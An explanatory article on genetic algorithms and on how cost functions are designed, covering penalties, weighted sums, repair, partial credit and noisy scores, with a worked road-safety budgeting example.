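# Genetic algorithms and the difficulty of specifying their cost function in advance

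## How a genetic algorithm searches, and where the cost function enters

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It suits problems where there are too many possible solutions to try them all but any one can be scored, such as designing a timetable, shaping an aerial or choosing a controller's settings. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, called the population. It scores each candidate, then builds the next population by copying, mixing and slightly altering the ones that scored well. Each new population is called a generation.

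The designer writes the rule that gives each candidate its number. The rule is called a cost function if lower numbers are better and a fitness function if higher numbers are better, and a minus sign turns one into the other. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no formula for the problem and no knowledge of why one candidate beats another. But because it lacks that knowledge, anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the rule has no influence on which candidates breed.

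Biologists were simulating selection on computers in the 1950s. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel applied evolution strategies, which work mainly by mutating lists of real numbers, to engineering problems. The genetic algorithm itself comes from John Holland at the University of Michigan, who described it in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). His students had been testing his "genetic plans" since 1970 and found that the plans typically did better than random search, according to *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008). Holland wanted to understand adaptation in nature. Most people who have built genetic algorithms since then have wanted to optimise something, according to the review *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021).

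### The loop, worked on a small example

In this invented example, a town has 10 units of money to spend on road safety and eight measures to choose from.

| Position | Measure | Cost | Yearly fall in actual injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 18 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | D | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | E | 7 | 22 |
| 6 | F | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | G | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | H | 6 | 0 |

Measure H replaces hospital reports with a form that injured people fill in themselves. It prevents no injuries.

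The algorithm encodes each candidate plan as a string of eight bits, one for each measure, with 1 for "buy" and 0 for "leave". For example, 10000100 is the plan to buy A and F. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible plans.

The number of allowed values rarely matches the number of bit patterns so neatly. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, gives the example of a setting with exactly 1,200 allowed values. Ten bits cover only 1,024 values, so the designer needs eleven, which produce 2,048 patterns and leave 848 without a meaning. The designer must then decide how to score those 848, perhaps by giving them the worst possible value or by mapping them to allowed values that already have a pattern. Whitley counts this as part of designing the evaluation function, so the designer makes some scoring decisions before considering what makes a good plan.

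The algorithm scores each plan by the town's rule, which is the number of injuries prevented minus 5 for every unit spent over 10. The designer chose the 5, and a different figure can change which plan wins. Plan 10000100 costs 5 units and prevents 16 injuries, so it scores 16. Plan 01010000 buys B and D, which prevent 39 injuries but cost 11 units, so it scores 34. The example population also includes 00100010, which buys C and G and scores 13, and 00001001, which buys E and H, overspends by 3 units and scores 7.

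**Selection** makes better-scoring candidates more likely to become parents. In the oldest scheme, a candidate's chance is its share of the population's total score. With a total of 70, the plan that scored 34 has a 49% chance at each draw, and the plan that scored 7 has a 10% chance. Whitley compares this to a roulette wheel with slots of unequal width. Unlike some other writers, he also distinguishes a plan's evaluation, which does not depend on the other plans, from its chance of reproducing, which always does.

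Roulette-wheel selection has two problems. It can't handle negative scores, because a slot can't have negative width, and a plan that bought all eight measures would cost 34 units and score −30. It also barely favors the better plans once every plan in the population scores 33, 34 or 35, because the slots are then nearly equal. Tournament selection avoids both problems by drawing a few candidates at random and making the best of them a parent. With two draws, and the same candidate allowed to come up twice, the four plans above win with probabilities of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Rank selection sorts the population and gives each plan a chance of selection based on its place in the order. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* shows that ranking and two-way tournaments give identical results in expectation when those chances fall in a straight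 line from best to worst. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so the leading plan would have had the same chance of selection with a score of 3,400.

Selection pressure is how strongly a selection scheme favours the better-scoring candidates. In tournament selection, the designer sets it by choosing how many candidates compete in each tournament. In Miller and Goldberg's model (*Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*), more competitors mean higher pressure. Vié and colleagues note that if every tournament includes the whole population, weak candidates have no chance of being selected.

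Selection schemes differ greatly in speed. Goldberg and Deb worked out how long the best candidate takes to fill all but one place in the population under selection alone, without crossover or mutation. For 256 candidates with evenly spread scores, their formulas give roughly 1,400 generations under the roulette wheel and between 10 and 11 under two-way tournaments. Faster selection is not always better, however, and they suggest that Genitor, a scheme in which good candidates multiply very rapidly, needed large or multiple populations partly because it converged before the search had covered much ground.

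**Cross over.** Suppose the draw picks 10000100 and 01010000. One-point crossover cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the tails. Cutting after the third bit gives 100|00100 and 010|10000, so the children are 10010000 and 01000100. The first child represents buying A and D, which costs exactly 10 units and prevents 35 injuries, the best score of all 256 candidates. The second represents buying B and F and scores 20.

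That cut was somewhat lucky, since only two of the seven possible cuts, after the second bit and after the third, produce the winning plan. A cut after the first bit gives children that score 28 and 2, a cut after the fourth or fifth gives 14 and 31, and a cut after the sixth or seventh reproduces the parents. Designers also usually leave some pairs uncut. With a crossover rate of 0.9, which Vié and colleagues use as an illustration, one pair in ten passes to the next generation as copies.

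**Mutation** then flips each bit of each child with a small probability, typically below 1% according to Whitley. At 1%, about 92 in 100 eight-bit children are unchanged. Mutation is useful because crossover only rearranges bits already in the population. In the population of four, only one plan buys D. If that plan leaves no offspring, every string has a 0 in fourth place, and only mutation can put a 1 there. But if the rate is too high, mutation breaks up good strings as fast as selection can collect them.

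**Replace and stop.** The children replace the old population. Many designers add elitism, which means copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that the search never loses its best score. The loop ends after a fixed number of generations or once a candidate passes a set score. Vié and colleagues observe that most people fix the number of generations, since they can't tell in advance how many it will take to find an unknown answer.

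```
population = N random bit strings
repeat for G generations:
    score every candidate
    next = [ unaltered copy of the best-scoring candidate ]    (elitism)
    until next holds N candidates:
        parent 1 = best-scoring of k candidates drawn at random
        parent 2 = best-scoring of k candidates drawn at random
        with probability 0.9, swap their tails at a random cut
        flip each bit of both children with probability 0.01
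        add the children to next
    population = next
return the best-scoring candidate seen
```

The phrase "best-scoring" appears in the elitism step, the two tournaments and the return step. Apart from the encoding, only these steps use any information about the town's roads. Crossover and mutation would work the same way if the program were designing aerials.

### From a list of measures to a policy that acts

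The town's candidates are policies in the governmental sense of sets of measures. The same loop can also search for a policy in the machine-learning sense, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. This rule is usually a neural network, a layered calculation that takes in a description of the situation and puts out an action. Which action it puts out depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) describes one standard encoding, in which the network's layout is fixed beforehand and all its weights are treated as one vector of fixed length. That vector is the candidate, and its score is usually the sum of the rewards that the policy collects while it acts.

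Researchers call this neuroevolution. For years they applied it to small networks with fixed layouts. Some later work evolves the layout together with the weights, and other work searches over layouts and ignores the weights, as the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Uber AI Labs used a plain genetic algorithm to evolve networks of over four million weights to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Many people had assumed that the method would fail on networks with millions of weights. The population held 1,000 networks. Each network played a game, and its final score was its fitness. The top scorers became parents, a method known as truncation selection. To make a child, the program copied one parent chosen at random, without crossover, and added a small random amount,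 drawn from a bell curve, to every weight. It also copied the best network of each generation unaltered into the next.

Each game opened with a random number of idle moves, up to thirty, so a mediocre network could get a high score by luck. To choose the best network of each generation, the team therefore had the ten leading networks play thirty more games apiece and kept the one with the highest average score.

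On 13 games, the genetic algorithm performed about as well as the other methods. The genetic algorithm, DQN (a method that learns the value of each action) and an evolution strategy each had the best score on three games, and A3C (a method that adjusts the policy directly) had the best score on four. The genetic algorithm trained in about 4 hours on one desktop machine, compared with 7 to 10 days for DQN. But it used a billion frames of play, while the DQN figures come from runs of 200 million, so it was faster because it ran many games in parallel, not because it learned more from each one.

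The same paper includes random search as a control, which just tries networks and keeps the best. Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games and A3C on six. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score within one generation, when selection had barely begun. Some of these games were evidently easier than people had thought. Still, the genetic algorithm beat random search in every game, and its scores rose in all of them when the team ran it six times longer. Such and colleagues call the game-by-game comparisons preliminary. They compared a plain genetic algorithm with the original DQN, which already had stronger successors.

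### The schema theorem

Holland used schemata to explain why breeding from good candidates should beat trying candidates at random. A schema is a pattern with some positions fixed and the others open. For example, the schema `1**1****` matches every plan that buys both A and D. Its order is the number of fixed positions, here 2, and its defining length is the distance between the outermost fixed positions, here 3. A single eight-bit plan matches 256 schemata, so evaluating it gives a little evidence about each of them, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism.

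The theorem concerns how many copies of a schema to expect in the next generation. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives it in this form:

```
E[ m(H, t+1) ]  ≥  m(H, t) × f(H, t) / f̄(t) × (1 − pc × d(H) / (ℓ − 1)) × (1 − pm)^o(H)
```

Here m(H, t) is the number of candidates in generation t that match schema H, f(H, t) is their average fitness, and f̄(t) is the average fitness of the whole population. The two brackets account for copies lost when a crossover cut or a flipped bit breaks the schema. In them, pc and pm are the probabilities of crossover and mutation, d(H) is the schema's defining length, o(H) is its order, and ℓ is the length of the string. Before these losses, a schema gains copies in proportion to how far its fitness is above the population average.

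Ten plans buy both A and D, and they score one and a half times the population's average. With a crossover rate of 0.9 and a mutation rate of 0.01, the theorem's lower bound on the expected number of such plans in the next generation is 10 × 1.5 × 0.614 × 0.980, or 9.0. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the combination will keep even its current ten copies. If the town had listed A and D next to each other, the bound would have been 12.8, although the order of the rows in the table has no effect on road safety.

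From this result Holland and his students arrived at the building block hypothesis, which says that a genetic algorithm works by finding short, low-order schemata with above-average fitness and combining them into better and better strings. Nobody contests the inequality, which follows from elementary probability. Most of the dispute is about the step from the inequality to the hypothesis. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) collects the objections. Heinz Mühlenbein called the theorem "almost a tautology, only describing proportional selection", and said it leaves out why crossover builds better substrings. Nicholas Radcliffe pointed out that it holds even for random representations. If the town had assigned bit strings to plans by drawing lots, the inequality would still be true, but there would be no reason to expect two good parents to have a good child. *Towards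 a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) adds that none of Holland's other analyses fully supports the hypothesis, and that the field treated it more as an assumption than as something to test.

White defends the theory against critics who object that the bound covers only the next generation, and that a schema's average fitness shifts as favoured strings fill the population. He replies that later work, much of it by Riccardo Poli, replaced the inequality with an exact equation and produced a version that can be applied over successive generations. He accepts that a stronger form of the hypothesis, on which the algorithm settles on whichever class of strings has the best average, is probably false, but he finds the ordinary form vague enough to have true readings.

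The schema theorem describes selection fairly well but does little to explain why a genetic algorithm succeeds. In the formula, f is the score under the cost function as written, so a pattern that scores well for a bad reason spreads just as fast as one that scores equally well for a good reason.

### No free lunch

Another piece of theory applies to every search method that learns about a problem only through scores. David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for search in the 1990s, and people have misquoted it ever since, which is the complaint of McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*. Take a fixed set of candidates and consider every possible way of attaching scores to them. Averaged over all of those ways, any two search methods perform equally well:

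```
sum over all f of performance(a₁, f, m)  =  sum over all f of performance(a₂, f, m)
```

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two methods, f is one way of assigning scores to candidates, and m is the number of different candidates each method has tried. Performance can be any measure calculated from the scores seen so far, such as the best one. Since random search is also a method, a genetic algorithm can do no better than random search on this average. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that seeking good scores also does no better on this average than seeking bad ones.

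This is less absurd than it sounds, because the theorem's average includes every possible way of assigning the scores to the plans, and only a tiny fraction of these give similar plans related scores. In the real problem, similar plans do tend to have related scores, which makes it sensible to breed from good ones. The plan with A and D scores 35, for example, and adding F changes the score only a little, to 32. If the town's 256 scores were written on cards, shuffled, and dealt one to each plan, a plan's score would be no guide to its neighbours' scores.

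A sharpened version of the theorem makes the condition exact. Equal performance holds over a set of functions if, and only if, the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for any function in the set every reshuffling of its scores is in there too. That gives an escape route. Mathematicians have shown that common families of problems, the travelling-salesman problem among them, are not closed in this way, so on those families one method can truly beat another. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* extends the condition to problems that turn up with unequal probability, and its conclusion is that one cannot expect practice to meet it. (McDermott thinks part of that argument too quick, because it treats the problems people care about as if someone had drawn them at random from all conceivable collections.)

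The theorem therefore does not imply that genetic algorithms are useless on real problems, and McDermott concludes that researchers can ignore it in many common situations. Wolpert would add that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose a method. A method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets, so anyone who prefers a genetic algorithm still has to argue that it suits their problems. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Vié and colleagues' claim that genetic algorithms have "an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation" is incomplete without a list of the problems it applies to.

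All of this takes f as given. A method perfectly matched to its problems is good at finding high scores, but the theorem does not show whether those scores are worth finding.

### When many evaluations are worth their cost

The town should not use a genetic algorithm, because a computer can list all 256 plans in an instant. Even with many more measures, choosing among them under a budget is a knapsack problem, for which there are well-known exact methods. In 1994 Whitley put the limit for simple enumeration at about 30 bits, or roughly a billion candidates. Computers have become much faster since, but with 400 bits there are too many candidates for any machine to list.

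He calls the genetic algorithm a "weak method", a term from artificial intelligence for one that assumes little about its problem. Such a method is useful mainly when little is known about the problem. If a specialised method exists, it will often do better. If the score changes smoothly and someone can calculate its slope, following the slope usually takes far fewer trials. The genetic algorithm is better suited to problems with many separate peaks or abrupt jumps, where settings interact so strongly that nobody can adjust them one at a time, or where the score comes from a simulation that nobody can differentiate. It has performed respectably on some of these problems. Vié and colleagues cite studies in which genetic algorithms came close to the best order for jobs on a production line sooner than simulated annealing, a rival method that alters one candidate at a time.

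If one evaluation takes an hour, Whitley calculates, 10,000 evaluations take over a year, which is enough for only about 50 generations of a population of 200. Evaluation time, rather than theory, usually determines how large the population can be and how many generations it can run. Candidates can be scored independently, so running evaluations in parallel helps a great deal. Such and colleagues cut their Atari training from about four hours on a desktop to about one by spreading it over 720 processor cores. Tuning adds to the time, because population size, mutation rate and selection pressure all affect the result, and finding good values usually requires running the search several times. Such and colleagues tested 36 combinations of settings on six games before choosing one for all 13.

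Scores that are quick and easy to obtain make the method practical, so designers have good reason to look for them. A simple formula takes less time and effort than a simulation, and a simulation takes less than a trial on a real road.

### What the designer wants, what the function contains, what the evaluator returns

So far, "the score" has referred to three separate things. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The town wants fewer people hurt on its roads, and very likely other things too, such as not moving the danger from one district to the next. The cost function is the written rule, which here is the fall in injuries minus 5 for every unit overspent. The score is the number a particular candidate receives from the evaluator, which may be a table of estimates, a simulator, a set of tests, a trained model or a person.

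The cost function can fail to match the objective. The town's rule ignores who gets hurt and where, so it scores a plan that protects only the town centre the same as one that protects everybody, provided the totals match. If the town couldn't observe injuries and used hospital reports instead, the function would contain a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and H would then earn points.

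The score can also be wrong even when the function is exactly right. The 21 injuries that D is credited with preventing are an estimate. If the true figure is 15, the plan with A and D prevents 29 injuries a year, and the best choice within the budget is A, B and F with 34. Rereading the function would not reveal this mistake, because it is in the estimate. Whitley points out that in control problems a strategy may face more situations than anyone could test, so the evaluator samples a few and its result is approximate and noisy.

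Sometimes there is no written cost function, and a person scores each candidate instead, as in the evolution of images or music. Any error is then a direct mismatch between what that person wants and the score they enter.

A noisy score and a wrong cost function need different repairs. Such and colleagues gave their leading networks thirty extra games, which brought the measured score closer to the true average under the written function. If the designer had cared about something other than points in an Atari game, more games would not have helped.

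## Turning what is wanted into a single score

A genetic algorithm uses a single score for each candidate to choose which ones to breed, but most designers want several things at once. Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, calls the evaluation function "the only link between the problem and the algorithm". The designer must decide what to measure, which cases to test, how to combine unlike quantities, how to treat candidates that break a rule, and how much credit to give for partial success. Any of these decisions can change which candidate scores highest.

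### What to count, and on which cases

The town's table has a single column for injuries, so a broken wrist and a death weigh the same. Counting only deaths could make plans hard to compare, because a small town may have just one or two road deaths a year. Injuries are more frequent and easier to estimate, and for this reason designers often settle for an indirect measure of their main concern.

The choice of test cases matters just as much. Suppose one plan prevents 40 injuries in a dry year and 20 in a wet one, while another prevents 29 in either. The first plan has the better average, 30 to 29, but the second has the better worst year, 29 to 20. If the designer simulates only dry years, the first plan wins 40 to 29, and nobody notices the choice between judging plans by their average and by their worst year.

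Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe a search in which the test cases mattered more than the instructions. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs through mutations written by a large language model. One task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n board so that every row and column has exactly one bare square. The instructions asked for a program that worked for every n, but the team scored the programs only on boards whose side was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. The instructions could influence the mutations, but selection depended only on the score. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all the perfect squares, but its program was only sometimes optimal on other boards.

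### Adding unlike things together

The usual way to combine several measures is a weighted sum:

```
score(x)  =  w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x) + … + wₖ fₖ(x)
```

Each f is one measure of candidate x, and each w is the weight on that measure. In Michalewicz's version, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Suppose the town considers only plans that cost 10 units or less, but would also like to save money. It gives injuries prevented and units left unspent a weight of 0.5 each. The plan with A and D prevents 35 injuries and leaves nothing unspent, so it scores 17.5, the highest of any plan. Now suppose the treasurer instead records money in thousands of pounds, where one unit is £100,000. The plan that buys nothing leaves 1,000 thousand pounds unspent and scores 500, while A and D still scores 17.5. Buying nothing is now the best-scoring plan, even though the town's preferences about roads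 and money haven't changed.

Even with the units fixed, small changes in the weights can have large effects. With money back in units of £100,000, the winners are:

| Weight on unspent money | Best plan | Units spent | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | A, D | 10 | 35 |
| 0.76 | A, B | 9 | 32 |
| 0.78 | B | 5 | 18 |
| 0.80 | none | 0 | 0 |

Designers often try to remove the effect of units by dividing each quantity by its largest possible value, but they still have to choose which largest value to use. All the safety measures together would prevent 90 injuries, but no plan within the budget would prevent more than 35. With equal weights and money divided by 10, buying nothing scores highest if injuries are divided by 90. If they are divided by 35, B alone ties with A and B together.

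A weight is easier to judge when expressed as an exchange rate. With a weight of 0.74 on money, one unit of money is worth about 2.8 injuries, and with a weight of 0.80 it is worth 4. A council can argue more sensibly about how many injuries it would accept to save £100,000 than about the second decimal place of a weight. If it can't agree on a rate beforehand, it can keep the objectives separate and choose among the trade-offs after the search.

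### Constraints as prices

A budget is supposed to be a limit, not one more thing to trade. But the town's rule subtracts 5 points for every unit overspent, and this too is an exchange rate. Michalewicz points out that a weighted sum applied to constraints is equivalent to a penalty. If the rate is too low, overspending is worth the price:

| Points lost per unit overspent | Best plan | Cost | Injuries prevented | Score |
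|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything except H | 28 | 90 | 72 |
| 3 | A, B, D, E | 22 | 75 | 39 |
| 3.25 | A, B, D | 15 | 53 | 36.75 |
| 3.75 | B, D | 11 | 39 | 35.25 |
| 5 | A, D | 10 | 35 | 35 |

With a penalty of 3 points for each unit over the budget of 10, the plan with A, B, D and E costs 22 units and scores 75 minus 36, or 39, which beats the 35 of the best plan within the budget. This is partly because E prevents 22 injuries for 7 units, a little over 3 per unit, so it is still worth adding at that penalty. At 4 points, the plan with B and D ties with the plan with A and D. The highest-scoring plan is certain to stay within the budget only if the penalty is above 4 points. An algorithm that returned the 22-unit plan would have searched correctly, because that plan is the best of the 256 under the 3-point rule.

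The town can find the threshold of 4 because it can list every plan. A designer with a larger problem usually can't list every candidate, but can sometimes make the penalty for one violation at least as large as the most a candidate could gain. Georgiev and colleagues did this in a problem about choosing as many of the numbers from 1 to N as possible while every pair obeyed a rule. The score was the fraction of the numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. Since the fraction can't exceed 1, any set with a positive score obeyed the rule. The town could get the same guarantee with a rate of 90 points per unit, because no plan prevents more than 90 injuries.

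However, heavy penalties can spoil the search itself. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, tested this on a standard engineering problem, designing a welded beam at the lowest cost, with four dimensions to choose and five constraints to satisfy. Deb ran a genetic algorithm from 50 different starting populations for each penalty rate. At a rate of 1, 13 of the 50 runs found no valid design in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. At higher rates, every run found a valid design, but in most cases the best one was more than 50% above the best known cost. Deb attributed this to the first valid design having such an advantage over invalid ones that its copies took over the population before the search had found anything better.

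The harshest penalty, called the death penalty, is to discard every invalid candidate. Michalewicz tested it on five problems in which valid candidates made up at most 0.5% of the search space. It did worse than the other methods he tested, even though it had the advantage of starting from a valid population. One reason is that discarding an invalid candidate can also discard parts that a good plan needs. In the town's example, one parent of the best plan was B with D, which was a unit over budget, and discarding it would have removed the population's only copy of D.

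Researchers have tried many ways of avoiding a single fixed rate:

- **Graded static penalties** charge a higher rate for larger violations. Michalewicz calculates that one such scheme needs 45 parameters for five constraints and four levels of violation.
- **Dynamic penalties** rise as the search goes on. If the town's rate rose by 0.1 points each generation, the budget would begin to hold after generation 40, by which time the population might have lost the pieces of the best valid plan. Michalewicz found that one dynamic method sometimes settled early on an invalid solution, or on a valid one far from the best.
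- **Adaptive penalties** respond to the search, for example by charging more while most of the population is over budget. *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) reports that adaptive penalties seem to outperform static ones, but also that more sophisticated methods have more parameters to set. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, make the same complaint about the extra parameters.

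So the designer who adopts an adaptive penalty no longer has to guess one rate, but has to guess how the rate should change.

### Repairing candidates, or ranking valid ones first

Another approach is to turn each invalid candidate into a valid one. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) applies a greedy repair to knapsack problems, which repeatedly removes the item with the lowest value for its weight until the rest fits. For the town, the repair drops the measure that prevents the fewest injuries per unit of money. If a plan buys A, D and H, the repair drops H and leaves A and D, the best plan of all.

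The same repair can never turn a plan that buys A, B and D into one that buys only A and D, because B has the best ratio of the three and is always kept. The result is either A and B or B alone. *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (2015) cites studies of other evolutionary methods in which repair biased the search and hindered exploration in this way. *A Theoretical Assessment of Solution Quality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) notes that repair has been more efficient than penalties in experiments on knapsack problems. It then proves that an evolutionary algorithm with repair can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value in a reasonable time, whether the repair removes items by ratio or at random. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns the worst case and the experiments concern typical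 ones.

Designers can reduce the bias by using the repaired version only to calculate the score and leaving the original string in the population. Michalewicz mentions a rule of thumb from Orvosh and Davis that replacing 5% of invalid candidates with their repaired versions works best on many problems of this kind. Designers also need to know how to repair a candidate. This is easy for a budget, but *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) warns that for some constraints it can be as hard as solving the original problem.

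Deb's own proposal needs neither a penalty rate nor a repair procedure. It applies three rules in each tournament between two candidates:

1. A valid candidate beats an invalid one.
2. If both are valid, the one with the better objective value wins.
3. If both are invalid, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Because the rules never compare injuries with overspending, nobody has to decide how large the penalty for each unit of overspending should be. The rules can also save work, because the algorithm doesn't need to calculate the objective for invalid candidates.

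Michalewicz reported that an earlier method by Powell and Skolnick, which also ranked every valid candidate above every invalid one, often got stuck on invalid solutions when few valid ones existed. Deb thinks this happened because the method compared invalid candidates by adding the objective to the penalty, so one with an excellent objective could win despite its violations. He ran both methods on a problem in which valid solutions occupied a thin crescent, about 0.7% of the search space. With a penalty rate of 1, the older method found no valid solution in 11 of 50 runs. Deb's method found one in every run and came within 1% of the optimum in 58% of them.

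Only part of that success came from the rules. Those runs encoded candidates as real numbers, and when Deb used bit strings with the same rules, only two runs in 50 came within 1%. On a second problem, with 38 constraints, the bit-string version found no valid candidates in nine runs. Deb also added measures to keep the valid candidates different from each other. Rahimi and colleagues list loss of diversity as the main weakness of this method, and it would affect the town's population. Under Deb's rules, B with D falls from first place to third, behind two plans that prevent 16 and 13 injuries, and its chance of winning a two-way tournament drops from 7/16 to 3/16.

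Feasibility-first ranking is a good default if the limit is absolute and valid candidates aren't too hard to find, but it is the wrong choice if the limit is negotiable. For example, B with D prevents four more injuries than the best plan within the budget and costs one more unit. A council that would pay for that has an exchange rate between money and injuries, so it should use a penalty instead.

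### When the size of the scores matters

To use roulette-wheel selection, the town must first get rid of its negative scores, which it can do by adding 30 to the score of every plan. That changes nothing about the merits of the plans, but it changes their chances considerably:

| Plan | Score | Roulette wheel | Wheel, 30 added to every score | Wheel, scores squared | Two-way tournament, in all three cases |
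|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D | 34 | 49% | 34% | 71% | 44% |
| A, F | 16 | 23% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| C, G | 13 | 19% | 23% | 10% | 19% |
| E, H | 7 | 10% | 19% | 3% | 6% |

In roulette-wheel selection, multiplying every score by ten doesn't change any plan's chance of being selected, because each plan's share of the total stays the same. Adding a constant or squaring the scores does change the shares, so the way scores are recorded can affect selection pressure. Neither change affects tournament or rank selection, because they use only the order of the scores.

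These schemes can't correct the order of the candidates. If the treasurer's thousands of pounds put the empty plan first, a tournament will favour it as reliably as it would favour a good plan. Under Deb's rules, the way violations are combined can also change the order. Squaring doesn't change which of two single violations is smaller, but it can change which total is smaller. If one candidate exceeds two limits by 3 and 0 and another exceeds them by 2 and 2, the first has the smaller total, 3 against 4, but the larger total of squares, 9 against 8.

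### Credit for partial success

If only complete success earns points, every candidate in an early population may score zero, which leaves selection no basis for favoring one over another. A graded score avoids this by giving partial credit to candidates that are closer to success.

The touching-cylinders problem is a clear example. It asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can be arranged so that each touches all the others. Mathematicians had already proved that they can, and Georgiev and colleagues used the problem to test AlphaEvolve. An obvious score would be the number of touching cylinders, with a score of minus infinity for an illegal arrangement. But two cylinders of radius 1 touch only if their central axes are exactly 2 apart. Moving a pair of axes from 2.5 apart to 2.1 is a clear improvement, and the count would not register it. The team minimised this instead:

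```
loss  =  sum over all pairs of cylinders of (2 − distance between their axes)²
```

Moving from 2.5 to 2.1 now reduces that pair's contribution from 0.25 to 0.01. If two cylinders overlap, so that their axes are less than 2 apart, the formula penalizes the overlap as much as a gap of the same size. The search can therefore pass through impossible arrangements before reaching a possible one. The loss is zero only when every pair touches, so the graded score and the original question have the same solutions.

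Georgiev and colleagues report that the distance-based score made the search faster and more successful than a count. With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the loss to around 10⁻²³ in two hours. The computations behind the earlier proof took about four months of processor time for one solution, but AlphaEvolve's arrangement still needs a proof. With eight cylinders, the loss never fell below 0.003. This is consistent with the geometry, since eight cylinders must satisfy 28 conditions with only 26 adjustable quantities, while seven must satisfy 21 conditions with 22 quantities. The team recommends continuous scores only for some problems. It also had to require that the cylinders meet inside a fixed cube, because rounding errors could otherwise give nearly parallel cylinders misleadingly good scores.

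A search can reach a low loss even when no solution exists. In another problem, the team looked for a set of points, no three in a line, that avoids forming any convex polygon with a given number of corners. For hexagons, they searched for 17 points and used the number of convex hexagons as the loss. AlphaEvolve found 17 points with just one, but a loss of zero was impossible because mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points must form at least one convex hexagon.

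Partial credit can also give a poor candidate a decent score. In the tiling problem, the team scored each board by adding the number of tiles to a penalty for every row or column with too many or too few bare squares. On a 36 × 36 board, an easy valid tiling uses 70 tiles and the best uses 45. A single tile covering 35 rows and 35 columns leaves 36 bare squares in the last row and 36 in the last column, 35 too many in each, so its penalty is 35 + 35 and its score is 71. This nearly useless board scores only one point worse than the easy tiling. The penalty did not stop AlphaEvolve from finding the optimum, which scores much better than both.

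The danger is greater when a candidate can collect partial credit repeatedly. Suppose a designer is evolving a controller for a robot that must carry a parcel to a door. A delivery earns 100 points and ends the run, which otherwise lasts 300 seconds. No controller in the first generation delivers anything, so the designer adds 1 point for every second the robot spends within a metre of the door. A robot that arrives after 60 seconds and delivers at once earns about 100 points. One that arrives at the same time and waits beside the door until the run ends earns 240. Selection will favour waiting, so the points that helped the search get started now keep it from producing a controller that delivers.

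The designer could instead award up to 50 points, once per run, for the closest the robot ever came to the door. Early controllers would still get credit for approaching, but waiting would earn nothing, and any robot that delivered would beat any that did not. In general, a candidate must not be able to earn more by stopping short than by finishing. This can be hard to check if there are many intermediate rewards, because the designer has to think of the combinations that the search might find. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, since a robot in a dead end behind the door is very close to it but would have to move away before it could deliver the parcel.

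### Noisy scores and expensive ones

The town's figures are estimates, and two estimates for the same plan would usually differ. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 injuries, and the plan with A and D truly prevents 35 injuries while the plan with A, B and F prevents 34. If each plan is estimated once, the better plan gets the higher estimate only 56% of the time. Averaging 25 estimates for each plan raises this to 76%, and averaging 100 raises it to 92%.

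Those repeats use up evaluations that could have gone to new candidates. If the town can run 50 generations with one trial per plan, it can run only two with 25 trials per plan. A noisy search with 50 generations will often do better than an accurate one with two. Some of the noise also averages out across the population, because a useful measure such as D appears in many plans and each plan gets a separate estimate.

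Accuracy matters most where one mistake has lasting effects, as it does under elitism. If the program once estimates that a plan prevents 40 injuries when it really prevents 28, and never scores it again, the plan stays in the population as the supposed best until another plan scores above 40. Scoring the leader again in each generation takes one extra trial and lets the program correct the error. Such and colleagues gave extra games to their ten leading Atari networks, which added only 300 games per generation to the first 1,000. Doing the same for the whole population would have taken 30,000.

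Repeating a trial can't remove an error that is the same every time. If the town's simulator contains no cyclists, averaging a hundred runs will give a more precise figure that still leaves cyclists out. A better simulator might fix that, but it would probably take longer to run, so the designer has to choose between testing more candidates and scoring each one more accurately.

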